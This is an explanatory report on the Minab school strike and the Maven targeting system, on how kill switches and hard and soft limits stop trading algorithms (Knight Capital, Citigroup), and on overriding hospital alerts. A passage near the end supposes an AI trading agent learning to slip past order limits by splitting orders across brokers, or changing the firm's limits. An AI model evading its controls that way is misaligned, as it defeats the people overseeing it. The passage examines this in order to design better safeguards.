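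The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it unable to meet current needs. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the Pentagon's revised targeting manual still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update MIDB's critical information on several thousand targets in the country.

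### The days before the strike

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's report for the news agency Xinhua, reports that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault in late February, which left little time to finalise the targets. Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply them quickly, according to CNN's sources. Analysts first updated information on missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most immediate threat, and left many fixed sites for later. The summary adds that an image from December 2025 showed people playing in the school yard.

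The software that staff used to develop targets had a safeguard that displayed alerts when information needed checking again, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, which cites the same CNN report. Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

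If that is accurate, it was the clearest chance to stop the attack. Commanders could have delayed strikes on every fixed target with an unresolved warning until somebody looked at a recent image. They had the authority to do so, and their duty to verify targets gave them grounds. Time was short, but only because their superiors had chosen the date and scale of the assault.

The commanders' information is harder to judge. The alerts reportedly marked the records as old, which is much less alarming than a note that one of the buildings was a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert, it would have done little to draw attention to Minab.

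The false classification then entered Palantir's Maven Smart System along with many others, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* describes Bloomberg's findings on this stage in detail. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken several hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within days, which would previously have taken weeks or months.

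Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. It is an unusual form of automation bias, because they seem to have relied on a check that the software was not doing. Anyone who assumed that Maven had checked for old intelligence had less reason to check for it themselves.

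Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to an anonymous source cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The new tools suggest that such a check was technically possible, though they don't show that Palantir had earlier promised one. Deciding who was at fault depends a good deal on what Palantir had told Central Command about Maven's limits, which is not public.

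About three dozen people, including lawyers and specialists in estimating civilian harm, took part between the first intelligence work and the launch. The responsible commander had to confirm that the intelligence was sufficient and that the precautions for civilians were adequate, and confirmed both. Investigators found that people throughout this process were confident that the site was still an IRGC facility. Most of them lacked the information they needed to stop the strike, and because they all relied on one database entry, they provided much less protection than three dozen independent checks would have.

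Two further checks might have supplied it. Before a campaign, a commander can order target vetting, an optional procedure in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable", but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted these targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

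The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who would have considered the civilian surroundings, who might be present, and less risky ways to attack. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams of these specialists by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab target, which officials involved in the investigation blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine, but no rule required them. Bloomberg leaves open whether a review would have prevented the strike. A specialist who started from the same database entry might have made the same mistake, though a recent image of the surroundings would probably have revealed a playground.

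None of the accounts describes anyone at Central Command who wanted to stop the strike and kept quiet for fear of punishment. Given the pressure from above, anyone who objected may have had little protection, but there is no direct evidence that this mattered here.

### Whether AI caused the error

Within days, people suspected AI, especially the language model Claude, but there is little support for the idea that Claude picked out the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the error probably did not result from new technology and that Claude does not directly create targets. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot had not played a decisive role.

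Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, made the fullest case that AI was incidental. Former military officials told him that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that the US has compiled over decades. They said people had failed to notice or record the changes in the satellite images. Albergotti added that AI could have prevented the disaster, since software can compare images pixel by pixel, and even a web search would have found the school. Reviewers who noticed something odd in the last day or two before a strike would normally have asked for such a comparison, but his sources did not know whether anyone had.

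He is right that the error began in the database. The entry was wrong years before the war, and a paper list would have contained the same mistake. But his article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied on Maven to catch outdated data. If that report is correct, "incidental" understates Maven's role, because Maven put an old label into a new list of recommendations and some of its users took the list as a sign that the label was still accurate.

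Maven's speed may also have mattered. Without it, the military would probably have approved fewer targets for the first day, and might not have reached a fixed, low-priority site until someone had updated its record. This is a guess. People demanded a huge first assault, and exhausted analysts using the same database without Maven could have approved the school too.

AI most likely passed the error on and made people less likely to catch it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI system deciding to attack the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to strike. His statement is consistent with everything reported about Minab, where people made the final decision using a false description of the building.

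The claim of over-reliance on AI comes from anonymous officials, and it would suit some officers to share the blame with software. CNN's sources instead emphasize that commanders saw the intelligence was old and went ahead, while Bloomberg's describe a long series of small failures by people who trusted the record. Both accounts could be true, since the commanders who bypassed the alerts may not be the staff who trusted Maven. But CNN's account points to a few senior people who had a real chance to stop the strike, while Bloomberg's spreads the fault among many people. The unpublished report could help settle who was at fault if it records what information the alerts contained about the Minab site and who dismissed them.

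### The death toll

Counts of the dead differ, even among Iranian officials. The most detailed count, from the prosecutor in Minab, includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
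|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 | Berliner Zeitung |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 | Los Angeles Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iranian Red Crescent, March | 175 | Not given | TimesLIVE |
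| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 pupils | TimesLIVE |

Human Rights Watch (2026) examined lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets. These matches support the lists but don't establish a total. Later, more detailed counts put the number of children killed at 120 or slightly more.

### What followed

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment also indicated US responsibility, according to CNN's sources. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, would normally then review all the intelligence on the strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered this third stage. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it, but one of CNN's sources responded that the two could have run at the same time.

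CNN's sources suspected another motive. In 2025 the same agency assessed that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had done less damage than President Trump said, and its director later lost his job. Analysts asked to explain Minab would presumably remember this history.

Admiral Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to investigate. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has kept it since. According to CNN's sources, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved. The sources said commanders still launching strikes could have used the material to avoid repeating the mistake.

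None of these accounts mentions a halt to Maven, which supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made it a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause limited to fixed targets with old records would have addressed the known fault at Minab while leaving most of the system running.

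In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a separate strike on the town of Lamerd. It concluded that the school was clearly recognisable as civilian and found no sign of military use. It also considered the US failure to update and verify the information to be more than negligence. The mission is an investigative body, not a court, so its findings are not legally binding.

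The US government rejected the mission's assessment. In July a White House official had told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that "the United States does not target civilians". The official was denying deliberate killing, but the mission's finding rests largely on the failure to check. Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, although neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

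Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September the Republican representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one article linked the strike to the dismantling of civilian-harm protections. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that in October Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

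Both houses have drafted provisions in the annual defence policy bill to force the report out. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. This deadline is weak because the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days need not begin while it does. The Senate's draft also covers other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October.

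The elections passed without the report being released. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike and had refused requests from senators of both parties to visit bases in the region. No one appears to have been publicly disciplined over Minab. International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* reports that Democrats have signalled they will investigate the handling of the war when they take control of both houses next year. Their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena the report and the officers who approved the target.

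## How a trading algorithm is stopped, and how the stops failed at Knight and Citigroup

Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. Trading firms use similar warnings, called soft limits, which a trader can click past. They also use hard limits, which block an order and which the trader can't override. Both kinds have failed, and regulators have published far more detail about those failures than anyone has about Minab.

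A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The algorithms at Knight Capital and Citigroup followed fixed rules, but they still did damage faster than the staff could work out what was happening. An algorithm that learns could do the same.

### From the algorithm to the exchange

Suppose a trading firm's algorithm is meant to sell 10,000 shares at about $40 each, or $400,000 in total. A fault adds three zeros to the number of shares, so the algorithm tries to sell 10 million shares for $400 million.

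Software first checks the order against the firm's own pre-trade limits, before the order is sent to an exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, makes these limits compulsory in the EU, and the UK kept the regulation after leaving. A firm must set a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order, a range of acceptable prices, and a cap on the number of messages it sends to an exchange. If this firm's maximum order value is $5 million, the software blocks the order without anyone having to spot the mistake.

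A different fault might send the correct 10,000-share order repeatedly, and every copy would pass the value check. RTS 6 therefore also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, perhaps because a client wants to sell that much. RTS 6 allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must check the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader can't release it alone.

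If a bad order gets past these limits, the firm can use its kill switch. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires every firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one algorithm and leave the others running. Article 14 separately requires the firm to have a way of shutting down the algorithm itself, so that it doesn't send new orders.

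The trader in charge of the algorithm monitors it, as does a risk control team that does not report to that trader. Their systems must alert them within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must at all times have either direct access to the kill switch or contact with someone who has it. A firm can therefore comply by giving them only a contact, who may disagree that the algorithm should be stopped. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to "challenge" traders when trading becomes disorderly, but it doesn't specify whose decision is final.

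Article 12 describes the kill switch as an emergency measure and leaves each firm to write its own policy on when to use it. So unlike the pre-trade limits, the switch may depend on somebody deciding that the situation is bad enough to use it.

### The broker's own limits

Many trading firms reach an exchange through a broker's connection, so the broker can also block their orders. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made brokers responsible for this in Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. Some brokers had been giving customers "naked" access, which let them trade through the broker's connection without any checks. These brokers might not know what their customers were doing and had no way to control it.

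When the SEC (2010) adopted the rule, it gave the example of an algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices a fault for two minutes, the algorithm will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be mistakes, before the orders reach the exchange. These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit or turn off a check. Under a narrow exception, a broker can hand certain checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

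Exclusive control separates the firm that wants the trade from the firm that can release it. The separation is incomplete, since the broker may not want to annoy a good customer. It disappears when a broker trades for itself, because the same company then sets the limits and wants the trades. Whether the limits hold then depends on how independent the risk department is.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

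An order that gets past the firm and the broker can still run into the exchange's limits. American exchanges keep a price band around each stock and prevent trades outside it. They start from a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and apply a permitted percentage:

- lower limit = reference price × (1 − permitted percentage)
- upper limit = reference price × (1 + permitted percentage)

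For shares in most large companies, the permitted percentage is 5% for most of the day. With a reference price of $40, the lower limit is $40 × 0.95 = $38 and the upper limit is $40 × 1.05 = $42. If the faulty algorithm pushes the lowest price on offer down to $38 and that price stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it for at least five minutes. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price.

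The band moves with the five-minute average price, so it catches sudden falls better than steady ones. If selling lowers that average to $39, the lower limit drops to $37.05. An algorithm that sells slowly could take the price well below $38 without causing a pause.

Finally, American exchanges stop trading in all stocks if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close. Falls of 7% and 13% each halt trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen after 3:25 in the afternoon, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. European exchanges also interrupt trading in individual securities, but the EU has no single halt for all of its stock markets.

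| Layer | Who or what stops the order | Ground | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's pre-trade limits | Software | The order breaches a limit on price, size or repetition | A designated person, after a risk check if the order was blocked |
| Firm's kill switch | Staff with access to it | An emergency, under the firm's own policy | RTS 6 leaves this to the firm |
| Broker | The broker's software or staff | The order exceeds a credit or capital threshold, or looks like a mistake | The broker |
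| Exchange | Software | The price reaches the edge of its band | The listing exchange, through an auction |
| Whole market | All exchanges together | The S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% | The exchanges, after 15 minutes or the next day |

At every layer except the kill switch, breaching a numerical limit can be enough to stop an order. Nobody has to show that the algorithm is faulty or that anyone did something wrong. The software blocks a $400 million order even if the client intended it.

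An officer who doubts one of Maven's recommendations has a much harder job, because they have to find a reason for the doubt and may have to defend it to a superior. With a numerical limit, the reason for stopping a trade is set in advance. Employees also need little protection, since none of them has to explain why they held up a profitable trade.

Numerical limits work well in trading partly because mistakes there are easy to measure. A firm can measure the value of its orders as it sends them, and if it blocks a good order by mistake, it can usually resend it a few minutes later at a slightly different price. A hospital that wrongly delays a scan may not get a second chance. Even in trading, someone has to set a sensible limit and connect it to a control that can block orders. Knight had not connected its limit to such a control, and Citigroup had not set the limit that would have been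 most useful.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it had installed software incorrectly. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

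The fault was in Knight's order router, software that split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

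In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to begin. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had removed Power Peg from all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

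Knight could first have caught the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The first emails arrived almost an hour and a half before the open, which gave staff far more time to act than they would have once trading began.

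When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. For 37 of those companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building in one of Knight's internal accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. If those positions had grown steadily, at roughly $148 million a minute, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

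The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so anyone looking at it had to know the number already. It sent no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to see where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. That made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too, and the incoming orders now activated it.

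The staff knew that something was badly wrong, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A rule such as "disconnect the router if this account passes its limit, then look for the cause" would have given them a reason to act before they understood the problem. Knight already had an automatic version of this rule in one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down by themselves when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

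Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This estimate is rough because the error probably got worse after staff removed the new code, and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first time it had enforced the Market Access Rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times the penalty, and it merged with another trading company, GETCO, the July after the loss.

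The SEC also criticised how Knight had responded to earlier errors. In October 2011 one of Knight's desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Signing a form once a year evidently did not give him the information he needed to find the fault.

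### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup had many more limits than Knight, and they prevented most of the damage. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at its London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the trader created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

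The screen had a field that should have revealed the mistake. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a data feed was down that day, and the software used a price of −1 in place of the real one. The field therefore read −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

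At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings. It showed only the first 18, and the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all. Most were soft warnings, but 65 came from hard limits, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which regulates the safety of banks in Britain. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", which meant dismissing the warnings and letting the orders through. The trader chose to override without scrolling down.

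The hard limits blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed $248 billion from the basket. A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked it before it reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
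| The trading system rejected it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| It was still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm sold it | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm that received the orders was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, which also limited the damage. It still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. The timing makes it likely that the sales caused much of the fall, though the FCA says only that the two coincided.

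The trader was the first to realise what had happened. At 9:07 a risk screen showed a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30.

Two other teams could have raised the alarm earlier. One was covering for the team that usually watched these orders, which was on leave. It received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't pass them on. Its members were busy ringing other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling, and didn't realise at first that their own firm was selling. The second team, whose software had filtered out nearly all of the relevant alerts, emailed the covering team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later when nobody had answered.

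Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, together about £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor, and the firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors identified during that period, but not the ones that mattered most on 2 May.

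Knight and Citigroup each had to answer to a regulator that could question and punish them, so neither case left an accountability gap at the level of the firm. The regulators penalized only the companies in these decisions, although British rules can also make senior managers personally liable.

### Hard and soft limits compared

At Citigroup, the hard limits blocked more than half of the basket, but the soft limits stopped none of it, partly because of how their warnings were laid out. A single click dismissed all of these warnings. The most useful one was for a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but it displayed a notice that the software could not calculate the basket's value because market data was missing.

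But bad design can't be the whole explanation, because the trader accepted a short final confirmation window that showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. A clearer pop-up would probably have helped, but people who confirm orders all day may stop reading even clear ones.

The $2 billion hard limit on each order was too high to block the 291 orders that got through, which averaged about $670 million. Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million three days after the incident. London also had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. New York's limit was $4 billion, and the same limit in London would have blocked the entire $444 billion basket before any of it reached the market. Citigroup added it in London 11 days after the incident.

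Another automatic control suspended sales of a share if its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it for more than two years. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders.

Soft limits are still useful. If a firm set every hard limit low enough to catch small mistakes, it would keep blocking real orders, and its managers would soon come under pressure to raise the limits. It makes more sense to set a soft limit where an order becomes unusual and a hard limit where it can hardly be intentional. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, treats hard limits as compulsory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft limits with lower thresholds.

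The briefing also recommends making soft limits harder to ignore. Traders should have to take an active step, such as retyping the order's details, before they can dismiss a warning, and repeated warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading. Retyping might not have helped at Citigroup, because the trader could easily have typed 58 million into the same wrong box again. Typing the basket's total value in dollars would have been a better test.

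Under ESMA's briefing, a limit does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can bypass it. Traders must not get round a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, and any change to a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. The briefing is guidance and does not bind firms, but national regulators can use it when they inspect them.

### What regulators have found since

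Recent reviews suggest that most firms now have the right kinds of limit but are less good at setting them and at deciding who is in charge of them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But at some, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not specify who was allowed to operate each one.

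The FCA also found that some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls. This undermines the rule that gives compliance staff access to the kill switch or to somebody who holds it. A compliance officer who isn't sure what the algorithm is supposed to do will find it hard to tell a trader that it has gone wrong.

The flash crash of 2022 prompted ESMA and national regulators to carry out a wider review in 2024. They found that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that firms set and managed them in very different ways, which were "not always robust". One instruction in ESMA's resulting briefing is to compare the total of all the small orders an algorithm sends with the size of the original order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, and this check would have caught Knight's fault almost immediately.

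FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, found similar weaknesses among them. Its *Market Access Rule* lists the 2025 findings. Some brokers had set order limits that made no sense for their business, or had left certain types of order out of their checks. Others lacked procedures to make sure that temporary limit increases ended on time, which was also part of Citigroup's problem. Some had let a trading venue set their limits, even though the rule requires brokers to have exclusive control of them.

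Interviews from 2021 give some idea of why this happens. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on discussions of RTS 6 with 19 people who worked in or with British investment firms, including three regulators. Most of the firms had made a real effort to follow the rules, but the study identified fatigue, complacency, cost pressure, generous limits and too much reliance on outside expertise as the greatest threats to their controls. The interviewees came from the author's professional network, so they may not be typical, but their concern about generous limits fits what regulators found later.

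None of these reviews measures how often limits fail, or how many bad orders they stop. A firm could work out part of this from its own records, and ESMA now expects firms to count how many times each control is triggered.

### When stopping makes things worse

Cancelling an algorithm's orders does not undo the trades it has already made. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and was exposed to changes in their prices until it could close them. The kill switch in RTS 6 has the same limit because it applies only to unexecuted orders.

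A stop can also create a new risk if it interrupts a trade halfway. Suppose an algorithm buys $10 million of shares from a client and starts selling similar shares to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone presses the kill switch after it has sold $2 million, the other $8 million is unprotected. The mistake at Citigroup happened while the trader was building this kind of protection. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, the algorithm had sold so many shares that the firm stood to lose money if prices rose instead.

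The effect on other traders can be more serious. Some algorithms continually offer to buy and sell, and other traders rely on those offers. If several firms switch off such algorithms while prices are falling, there are fewer buyers and prices may fall further. Market-wide halts can also add to the selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading when the market fell by 5% and again at 7%. Both halts took effect on the first day, and again three days later within half an hour of the opening. China then suspended the scheme. It probably failed partly because the two thresholds were close together and investors hurried to sell before the next halt could trap them.

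A halt can also calm a market. During the American flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in a heavily traded futures contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. The two outcomes may have differed because of how far apart the thresholds were and how long traders expected to be locked out, but two cases are too few to prove it.

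ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) nevertheless calls an effective kill switch essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. RTS 6 addresses the objection by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, to have another way to manage the positions it leaves behind, and to test these arrangements every year. For example, a firm might block orders that would increase a position but allow orders that reduce it.

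The objection is a good reason to plan a shutdown carefully, but not to let a faulty algorithm continue. Every extra minute the staff at Knight waited added to the positions the firm would later have to sell, which made stopping more expensive.

### Learning algorithms and AI agents

A limit on the value of an order works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a fixed formula or a neural network. It can block a $400 million sale of shares without anyone understanding why the system placed the order. Hard limits are therefore unusually well suited to systems whose reasoning is difficult to follow, at least for preventing large, sudden mistakes.

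Some firms already use AI to produce signals about what to trade. ESMA's briefing mentions generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A conventional algorithm then turns the signals into orders, often without human involvement. ESMA tells firms to account for the risks of these signals when they set their limits.

Setting limits for a learning algorithm is hard because firms usually base them on past behavior, and the algorithm may behave differently next month. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Matthias argued that nobody fully controls a machine that keeps learning. A hard limit doesn't restore that control, but it lets the firm decide in advance the largest order the machine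 can send.

EU trading rules also give human approval less weight than American weapons policy does. Under Directive 3000.09, a missile counts as only semi-autonomous if an officer picked its target from Maven's list. Under the EU rules, an order counts as algorithmic trading if a program set its price, size or timing, even when a trader has to approve it. The definition excludes programs that only suggest an investment and leave a person to decide on the order and carry it out without an algorithm. Firms are still expected to have some checks against mistakes in such orders, but the detailed requirements of RTS 6 don't apply.

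According to ESMA, the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so it adds little to the safeguards in the trading rules.

Those rules are weakest against harm that builds up through ordinary-looking orders. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, could make bad trades of a normal size for weeks without breaching any limit on a single order. A limit on total losses would eventually catch it. Manipulation is harder to stop in time. RTS 6 requires firms to look for it with separate surveillance software, but that software may issue alerts as late as the next day.

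An agent might also learn to avoid the limits. If it is rewarded for completing large sales, it could learn, without any intent to deceive, that several small orders get through where one large order does not. Checks on the combined value of its orders should catch this within one firm, but they would work less well if the agent traded through several brokers, because each broker would see only its own share of the orders. If many firms' agents sold in response to the same news, each could stay within its limits while the market fell, and the exchanges' price bands and halts would be the only automatic stops left.

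Exclusive control becomes more important with agents. The American rule prevents customers from controlling their broker's limits. A firm that gives an agent wide access to its computers would likewise need to prevent the agent from changing the firm's limits. When the algorithm comes from an outside company, ESMA says the firm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

Agents could make the kill switch less precise. Under RTS 6, a firm should be able to trace each order to a particular algorithm, so that it can stop that one and leave the rest running. If an agent runs dozens of strategies and keeps rewriting them, the firm may know only that an order came from the agent. It would then have to stop the whole agent, including the trades that protect the firm from losses.

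## Who can overrule a hospital's triage score or alert

A trading firm's limits block orders automatically. Most hospital alerts are meant to prompt an action, such as a blood test or a drip, so overriding one requires a person willing to depart from the hospital's instructions.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a dispute over a software alert in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear that much extra fluid, and he warned that it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated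 the instruction, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

### From data to treatment

Staff and monitors record a patient's blood pressure, temperature, test results and history, and a model combines them into the score behind an alert like this one. Clinicians usually can't change the score, but they can correct a wrong entry and wait for the next calculation. The model also can't account for anything that nobody has recorded, such as how patients walk and how they answer questions, two examples that Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy professor at Berkeley, gave Scientific American.

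The hospital then sets the threshold above which an alert appears and writes a rule for how staff should respond. A triage score works similarly. Most American emergency departments sort patients into five levels of urgency, and the level determines who sees a doctor first.

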